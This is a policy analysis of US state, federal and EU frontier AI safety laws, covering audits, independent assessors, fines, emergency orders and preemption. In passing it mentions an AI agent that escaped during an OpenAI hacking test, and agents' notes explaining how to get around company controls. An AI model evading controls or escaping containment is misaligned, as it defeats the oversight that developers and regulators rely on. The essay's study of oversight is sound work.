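Even if the regulations are issued on time, they might be hard to enforce. The penalty clause for plans applies to a developer that "violates this section", meaning section 4. The minimum requirements come from regulations under section 3, which section 4 doesn't mention. The government could argue that the regulations define what counts as a valid plan, so a plan that falls short of them violates section 4. Adding one phrase to section 4 would remove the doubt.

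The first six months could be worse for incident reports. Developers must file them through a channel that the Under Secretary has until 28 August to create. If an agent escaped on 1 May 2027, the developer would have 72 hours to report it through a channel that might not exist yet. The developer would have to contact the police if it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but otherwise the federal government might not hear about the escape.

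State laws might not fill the gap, because the bill would immediately stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. If "new" means new since the bill's enactment, California's law would survive, but Illinois's plan and audit duties, which start in January 2028, might not. If "new" means anything beyond federal requirements, developers could spend a year with no enforceable duty to have a plan anywhere in the United States. Congress could avoid this by delaying the limits on each kind of state law until the matching federal duty begins.

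The duty to hire an assessor might never begin. It starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor "with capacity to accept an engagement", and the bill sets no deadline for granting a licence. If the first licence came on 1 December 2027, the largest developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an assessor, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

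An Under Secretary who opposed outside assessment could prevent it by approving nobody. A conscientious one might also approve nobody, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" acceptable risk. But approving just one assessor, with room for a single client, would start the deadline running for every very large developer, and most of them would have nobody to hire.

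### The EU's first year without fines

The EU published its Code in July 2025, the duties for new models began that August, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due a year later. Companies had detailed guidance before anyone could fine them, but only a few weeks before the duties applied. Going by Kodama and Chen's timetable, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months.

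The AI Act gives developers more time to bring older models into compliance, with a deadline of August 2027 for models released before August 2025. Many of those models will be far behind the frontier by then, so the exception probably matters less than it seems.

A breach during the year without fines might go unpunished. The Hugging Face intrusion happened in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. If OpenAI reported it late, the Commission could not have fined the company at the time, and it is less clear whether it could do so later for a breach that had already ended. But a developer still ignoring a duty in August 2026 could not complain of unfair surprise, because the duty had already applied for a year.

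## Who would check that the plan is sound and followed?

A regulator can enforce a plan only if someone finds out what the developer did. Suppose a developer promises that an outside team will spend 200 hours attacking its safeguards before each release, and that it will withhold any model that raises novices' scores on a biology test by 40 points or more. The team spends only 120 hours on the next model, which raises scores by 30 points, enough to be dangerous in this example. The developer broke its plan by falling short on testing, and the plan was also too weak because its threshold allowed the release of a dangerous model.

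| Check | Would it find the missing 80 hours? | Would it find that the threshold is too high? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public reading | Only if the company publishes the hours | Readers can object to the number but can't see the full test data |
| Whistleblower | Yes, if someone knows and reports it | Possibly |
| Office that receives the reports | Only if a report mentions the hours | Possibly, if it has the experts |
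| Compliance audit | Yes | No |
| Adequacy assessment | Probably | Yes |
| Regulator's own tests | No | Yes, if the tests are good enough |

### Readers and whistleblowers

Checking published documents takes the public little effort, and it has already produced results. The Midas Project made both of its complaints about OpenAI largely by comparing published plans with system cards. Readers can notice a missing document, a skipped risk category or contradictory statements. But if the system card in our example falsely reported 200 hours of testing, nobody outside the company would have a reason to doubt it.

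The developer's own employees might check that the plan is sound and followed. The Illinois General Assembly's act protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the state, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or punish them for it. The same protection applies if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. California has had much the same rule since January 2026.

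Large developers in Illinois must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. They must send the employee who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

The definition of a covered employee is narrow. An engineer who trains models and hears that the outside team stopped early may not be "responsible" for incident risk, and the members of that team aren't employees. Employees who aren't covered keep whatever protection Illinois's general whistleblower law gives them. There is also a gap in 2027, when an employee who reports a broken plan isn't necessarily reporting a violation of the Illinois act, because Illinois won't require a plan until 2028.

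The act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 is about something else. Other exemptions may protect these reports, but an employee deciding whether to come forward shouldn't have to rely on that.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a ban on firing employees who flag risks as one of four basic requirements associated with New York's law. The final act appears to leave this to the state's general labour law. Employees can notice problems between an auditor's visits, which may happen only once a year. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, which is probably its easiest omission to fix.

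### The offices that receive the reports

A competent office can compare a developer's filings with each other and with the news. If a developer describes its internal use as low-risk in three quarterly summaries and mentions an escaped agent in the fourth, officials can ask what changed. But they mostly see what the developer chose to write. SB 53 doesn't give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the test results behind a summary, so the state would have to rely on the Attorney General's subpoenas.

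Neither California nor New York seems to have published a staff or budget figure for this work. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, testified to the legislature two months after the governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act. She described the department's guidance on AI in insurance pricing, customer service and cybersecurity, but gave no figure for the new frontier AI office (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*).

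The department has built a specialist team before. Asrow said it had tripled the staff of its virtual currency unit and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. This is encouraging, but people who can supervise a cryptocurrency exchange can't necessarily judge a biology evaluation.

Government Technology reports that the New York office will "assess large frontier developers" and publish yearly reports. "Assess" may mean charging developers a fee rather than evaluating them, since "assessment" sometimes means a fee in the closely related Illinois act.

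Illinois has the clearest source of money. Each large developer must pay its share of what the agency spends on administering the act, including any deficit from earlier years. If the work cost $3 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of the minimum revenue a company needs to count as large. The agency could hire specialists without competing for tax money if it is willing to charge enough.

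The European Commission has said that the AI Office as a whole has more than 125 staff. That number includes people who work on subjects such as research and innovation policy, so it doesn't show whether the safety unit has the 100 people that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

### What happened in other industries

The best evidence on whether outside checks are worth the trouble comes from the RAND study of security rules in other industries. Mitch and colleagues looked at how the United States protects sensitive data and physical assets in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and electricity. They reviewed the literature and, between January and March 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The study counts seven sets of rules, although one of its tables lists eight. It identifies four elements that a compliance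 regime needs:

| Element | What it means | What happened when it was weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership and capacity | A body with authority, money and expertise | The health-data regulator lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |
| Requirements | Standards that companies can understand and that stay current | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade |
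| Verification | Independent checks that companies comply | Health-care organisations assessed themselves until audits found widespread failures |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a licence or contract | Some electricity companies ignored voluntary standards until Congress made them enforceable |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks. The health-care audits and the audits of self-certified defence contractors support this well, since both found basic protections missing.

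This evidence shows that audits find problems, but not how many they fix. The researchers had too little data on actual security to tell which regime worked best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

A bad check can also make a company seem more secure than it is. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security found that some tools missed known weaknesses, so businesses received certificates despite serious flaws. One security expert told the RAND team that rigid rules can lead companies to tick boxes instead of developing a broader security strategy.

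The comparison with AI is closer for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments. An auditor who checks whether a hospital encrypts its records knows what encryption is and why it helps. Nobody yet has a similarly settled list of what makes a frontier model safe, so the adequacy of a plan is harder to assess. An auditor can still check compliance, for example by counting the hours that an outside team worked.

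Incident reports can guide inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to report certain events and performance figures, then focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. None of the three state laws links incident reports to inspections in this way.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly further than California and New York. Each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

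Section 10 includes the duty to follow the plan, so the auditor would look for the missing 80 hours. It also covers transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and the ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15 instead, so an auditor wouldn't necessarily have to check whether a company told the state about every incident, but could check whether it followed the incident procedures in its own plan.

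The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors have such standards for company accounts but not yet for AI safety plans, so the first auditors of these plans will have to borrow methods from other fields. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

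The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it published. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to computer systems. A developer could argue that it need only supply documents, and an auditor who saw only documents would find it much harder to detect a false record.

The auditor's report must contain:

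- whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and the people involved
- any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If the state asks for the report itself, the act allows the developer to redact that too. The Attorney General could therefore learn that there was a material deviation without learning what it was, and might need a subpoena to find out.

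No developer appears to have had an audit under any of these laws. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was voluntary. Even in Illinois, the first audit reports may take a while, because the act sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit. The Illinois duty to follow a plan will also have been in force for only one day on 1 January 2028.

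### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives copies much of the Illinois audit for the developers it counts as large. The federal audit would be narrower, covering only compliance with the developer's plan. But the auditor would have better access, because the developer must promptly make its records, staff and systems available.

Very large developers would need both this audit and an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO). To get the licence it needs, an IVO must submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.

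The developer hires the IVO, which then assesses the company continuously and reports at least every six months. The assessment covers the plan, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including for models that only the company's staff use. Suppose that a developer receives a report on 1 June:

| Latest date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
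| 15 June | The developer describes to the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 22 June | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether this is enough |
| 1 July | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report |

Sending the report to both at once is a good rule because, once the report is final, the developer can't press for changes before the other recipient sees it. The developer also has to pass on an unfavourable opinion.

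Two weeks is too short to repair a serious weakness, but the developer only has to say what it intends to do. If it promises on 15 June to rebuild its monitoring system by September, the IVO has to judge the promise. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment in September to check whether the developer kept the promise. An extra assessment is also possible after a critical safety incident, much as nuclear regulators use incident reports to direct inspections.

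If the IVO finds the response inadequate, the bill doesn't automatically require the developer to do more. But the IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Could anyone apply the adequacy test?

The IVO can sometimes weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk without knowing the precise probability of a catastrophe. If a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits equal the expected cost of a catastrophe when its probability is 2%. The IVO then only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 2%.

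If credible estimates range from 0.01% to 0.5%, the model passes. If they range from 0.1% to 10%, the test is inconclusive, and a range that wide is realistic for an event that has never happened. Safe releases would narrow the range only slowly. Even if developers had released 100 similar models without a catastrophe, the risk per model could still be about 3%, by the same calculation that applies to failed hacking attempts.

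The benefits are uncertain too, and much of the evidence would come from the company that wants to sell the model. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count all the benefits or only the additional ones. If a rival already sells a model that is almost as good, the public would lose very little if the new one were blocked, but the developer could still claim the full $20 billion in benefits.

Less obviously, the test can also excuse a developer from using cheap safeguards. Suppose the expected loss from the same model is $10 billion, and a $50 million filter would reduce it to $1 billion. The model passes without the filter because $20 billion is more than $10 billion. The IVO's report must cover the corrections "necessary" to reach the acceptable level, and the filter isn't necessary for that.

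British safety law has a better test for such cases. It generally requires an operator to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An IVO could apply this test to the filter without estimating the model's total benefits, and the test would clearly require the filter. Congress could add this test to the existing one with a single sentence.

Under the bill as written, IVOs would probably rely on the benchmarks in their licensed methods and rarely attempt the full calculation. The Under Secretary would then set much of the real safety standard by deciding which methods to license. Developers would have a reason to choose an IVO whose benchmarks were easier to meet.

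### The regulator's own tests

A regulator that runs its own tests on a model doesn't have to trust the developer or anyone the developer pays. None of the three state laws gives an office the power to run such tests, and CAISI tests models only by agreement.

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over the documents it must keep and any other information the Office needs to judge compliance. The Office can evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the independent scientific panel that advises it. It may appoint outside experts and require access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

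The AI Office could therefore run its own biology test on the model in our example and find that the 40-point threshold was too high. It would need to demand the outside team's records to discover the missing 80 hours, because a model's answers don't show how long anyone tested it. Together, these two powers are stronger than anything in the US texts.

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August and doesn't appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation. Testing also requires staff who are as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who built it. If the AI Office has too few of these staff, it might miss a real danger, and the developer could then cite the test result in its own defence.

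### Objections to outside assessment

The most familiar objection is that the developer chooses and pays the people who check it. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification.

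The bill partly protects IVOs' independence. It requires rules on their conflicts of interest and funding, and an IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives the IVO a reason to report problems. But an IVO whose only customers are a handful of AI companies can hardly be financially independent of the industry, whoever owns it.

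It would be better for the government to assign the assessors and pay them from fees charged to developers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a randomised experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, but assessors chosen and paid by the developers they assess would have the same incentive to report favourably.

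Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them work for the companies that need assessing. If five developers each needed a team of 20, the country would need 100 specialists outside the companies. The bill lets IVOs subcontract to experts and has the Government Accountability Office study the market every year, but neither measure creates more experts. Compliance audits are easier to staff because much of the work is checking records and one biologist could advise several teams.

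Developers also worry about confidentiality, especially if one assessor works for two competitors. The bill lets them impose confidentiality rules on IVOs and redact the public reports. Officials can challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to review it and can see the full text if necessary. However, the bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary decides the developer redacted too much. It should require the developer to publish a corrected version.

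The immunity for IVOs is harder to defend. If a catastrophe happens, only people who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of those injured or killed, can sue a licensed IVO over its assessment of the model. They can sue only for wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly missed a flaw would owe nothing, even if the flaw caused $5 billion of damage.

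The argument for immunity is that no small organisation could survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Without some protection, there might be no IVOs at all. But Congress could cap an IVO's liability for carelessness instead of removing it altogether. A cap of, say, ten times the fee would leave the IVO with something to lose besides its licence. The immunity doesn't apply to firms that do only compliance audits. They are less likely to face such claims because they don't certify that a model is safe.

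Finally, assurance can come after a model has been released or even replaced. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about half a year, so a report every six months could describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced twice. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This helps, but the IVO has to notice the change first, and the developer can release a model without the IVO's approval.

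Germer's other point, about records made at the time, also applies to audits. An auditor who arrives in December can reconstruct a release decision from March only if someone wrote down the test results, the objections and the reasons for going ahead. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill expressly requires developers to make such records, although a developer may promise them in its plan. Legislators could require developers to complete a dated file before each release and bar them from altering it afterwards. An annual audit would still come after the release, but the auditor would have evidence of how the decision was made.

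## What can be done to a developer that does not comply?

If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its plan, the usual sanction is a fine. The maximum fine differs greatly between the regimes.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General |
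| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Morrison Foerster explains that the 2026 amendment cut New York's fines to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, bringing them closer to California's. A developer will probably publish one plan for the whole country, so breaking one promise in it could violate several state laws. Once the New York and Illinois duties take effect, each state could add its own penalty to California's.

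Failing to file a disclosure statement costs much less. New York's office can charge $1,000 a day after a hearing, and the federal bill sets the figure at $10,000.

The federal bill lets state attorneys general sue, but gives priority to the US Attorney General. A state must normally give notice before it sues. If the US Attorney General then brings a case over the same violations, the court must pause the state's case, which can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue, settle for a small sum and block the states from pursuing the same violations.

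### How many violations?

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. If a developer's plan promises to assign every new model a risk tier in each of three categories, and the developer releases three models without doing so, that could count as one violation, three or nine. The Midas Project's second complaint accuses OpenAI of a similar failure.

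| How the court counts | Violations | California's maximum | New York's maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One neglected duty | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One per model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| One per model and category | 9 | $9 million | $25 million |

The New York figures are based on the assumption that the higher maximum applies from the second violation in a lawsuit. If it applies only to a company that the state has penalised before, New York's column would match California's.

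The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. If the developer left all three models without tiers for 100 days, the maximum penalty would be $300 million, even counting only one violation per model each day. Daily counting works well for an overdue document, because the developer can stop the penalties by filing it. It is less clear how daily counting applies when a developer releases a model before running a test it promised. The government could argue that the violation continues until the developer runs the test, while the developer could reply that it broke its promise only on the day of the release.

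### Would the fines deter anyone?

Anthropic is a convenient example because it has disclosed its revenue to investors. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, or about $185 million a day and $128,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
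| New York, one later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for 30 days | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU maximum, based on 2026 turnover | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The EU figure assumes that Anthropic's 2026 revenue reaches $50 billion, which it should if the fourth quarter matches the third. But the Commission uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the maximum fine for a company growing this fast is based on much lower revenue. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter that year had been the same, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, which is less than a day of its current revenue.

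A more useful comparison is between the fine and what the developer gains by breaking its promise. Suppose the skipped test would have delayed a release by 14 days, the new model raises revenue by 5%, and computing costs take half of that increase. At Anthropic's scale, skipping the test would be worth about $65 million. If the developer finished the test two weeks late, it would owe at most $1 million in California and $14 million under the federal bill, so skipping the test would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught.

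The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion could deter this developer, since the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of paying it were above about 4%. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. If it were likely to charge only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above 43%.

Flat fines take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. Thirty days of federal penalties would cost a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue 6% of that revenue, twice the EU percentage. A company that barely counted as large under the bill, with $50 million of revenue over three years, would owe nearly two years of revenue. Judges could reduce these fines but couldn't raise them for the biggest companies. Congress could fix this by making the maximum fine a percentage of current revenue.

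### What a fine leaves out

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could matter more than a financial penalty. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general seek one to make a developer comply. If a judge ordered the developer in the example to take its model offline until it had run the test, most of the $65 million would disappear. In the EU, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses.

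Customers and investors may also react. Banks and hospitals often make suppliers promise to obey the law, so a court's finding of a violation could give them a reason to stop buying from the developer. Losing one customer that spends $100 million a year would cost the developer 100 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious legal risks, and shareholders can sue if a company misleads them. Anthropic has already warned that a federal investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). If news of a broken safety promise reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $5 billion.

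These reactions are hard to predict, and they depend on people finding out about the violation. A lawsuit is normally public, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. A developer that files late and corrects the problem after a private warning may suffer no damage to its reputation.

### Emergency orders

Fines punish a developer for something it has already done. For more urgent cases, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The three state reporting laws include no equivalent power.

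The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary could act first and explain why in writing. Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 June:

| Latest date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 June | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 11 July | The Secretary decides the application |
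| 16 July | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 9 October | A final order issued on 11 July lapses, unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days |

A court could hear only constitutional claims against the order before it became final, so the developer in this example would wait 40 days for any other review. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but would also decide the outcome or choose the officer who ran the hearing. A federal court in Washington, D.C. could overturn the final order only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

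An order suspending a model would cost a developer far more than any of the fines. If the model brought in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, a 40-day suspension would cost the company about $1.8 billion. Disobeying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by releasing nearly the same model under a new name.

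The weak point is the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. A Secretary could argue that any model already on the market with such a risk poses a "present" one, even if nobody expects an attack soon. Congress should require evidence that the harm itself could happen soon.

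The bill would limit the government too. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

Anthropic has proposed that the government should have to show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk before it can block a model. The proposal is in a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill also wouldn't require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

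| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides first | Secretary of Commerce | A court |
| When a judge is involved | After a final order | Before any block |
| Evaluators need a licence | Yes, for the largest developers | No |

Anthropic benefits from a rule that makes its models harder to block, but there is a good argument for the rule. The Secretary is a political appointee who might suspend the model of a company the president dislikes, and 40 days could ruin a release before any judge saw the evidence. Going to court can be fast, because US judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day.

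On the other hand, a judge would have to weigh technical and perhaps classified evidence that the government had only just gathered. I would let the Secretary act first but require a judge to approve the order within about a week. The Secretary could then act quickly enough to stop a dangerous release, and the judge's review would remove most of the opportunity for abuse.

A third version may come from the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing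 how much power the government should have.

### What enforcers have done so far

Authorities have responded to AI incidents in 2026 mostly with much older laws.

| Enforcer | Action | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Attorney General | Subpoena in September, lawsuit against OpenAI in November | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| 15 other attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI on 3 August | Consumer protection and data privacy |
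| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, then demands for testimony | Unfair or deceptive practices |

No authority appears to have publicly brought a case under a frontier AI reporting law.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI less than two weeks after it took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. None of their states has a frontier AI law like California's. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including any notes in which agents explained how to get around the company's controls, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers.

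They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The request was an understandable reaction to a test that got out of control, but a long pause would leave OpenAI, and anyone who reads its reports, knowing less about what its models can do. Demanding better isolation would have addressed the problem more directly.

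In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the investigation concerned possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

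The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually negotiates an order, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 order. An FTC settlement might therefore cost an AI company little at first but expose it to large penalties if it later breaks the terms.

Older laws can also produce larger fines than SB 53. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, or $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a false safety claim, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion.

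The reporting laws still help enforcers, because a published plan gives the state a specific promise to compare with what the company did. Such a promise is much easier to use in a deception case than a vague claim to take safety seriously. Consumer-protection law is a poor substitute for a duty to report, though, because a company that keeps quiet about an escaped agent may not have deceived any customers.

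### One national rule or several state laws?

State reporting laws could also lose some of their force if federal law overrides them (preemption). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that President Trump wants "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. But as of December 2026, no federal statute preempts the state frontier laws.

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The threat had some effect in Virginia, where legislators held back on AI legislation, but the Commerce Department missed its deadline to identify the onerous laws, according to MultiState's *White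 House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, so the administration's preemption theory remains largely untested.

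Congress clearly could preempt the state laws, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have narrowed their proposal for doing so. Their June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

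The July bill covers only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it has no three-year limit. It also preserves laws that apply to everyone, so California could still sue an AI company for unfair competition, though it might not be able to use a breach of SB 53 as part of the case.

The strongest argument for one national rule is expertise. A model that helps someone make a weapon endangers people in every state, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories. It makes little sense for 50 state offices to compete for the same few virologists, or to each store a copy of the most sensitive reports. California's voters also shouldn't necessarily decide the rules for a company in Texas.

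The three state laws are close copies, and a company with billions in revenue can handle their different incident deadlines by always meeting the shortest. That makes the common objection to a patchwork of state laws less convincing here, although Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives avoiding a patchwork as a purpose of the bill.

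Supporters of state laws can point out that the states acted while Congress did not, and that the FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from their laws. States can also enforce their laws when a federal administration is unwilling to enforce federal rules. That unwillingness is a serious concern, since one president has already revoked another's reporting rules.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". If Congress set weak rules and took years to revise them, states couldn't respond to new dangers in the meantime.

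The politics have since moved in the states' favour. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only those state laws that are less protective. This seems the better approach, because it would guarantee a national minimum while letting states go further.

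The federal bill would still need a test for which law is more protective. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only after someone had been injured, its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but its law would cover far fewer incidents. Comparing whole laws would lead to prolonged litigation. Congress could avoid most of it by letting states add duties wherever a developer can comply with both sets of rules. In this example, the developer would report every escape to the federal government within 72 hours and any escape that injured someone to the state within 24 hours.
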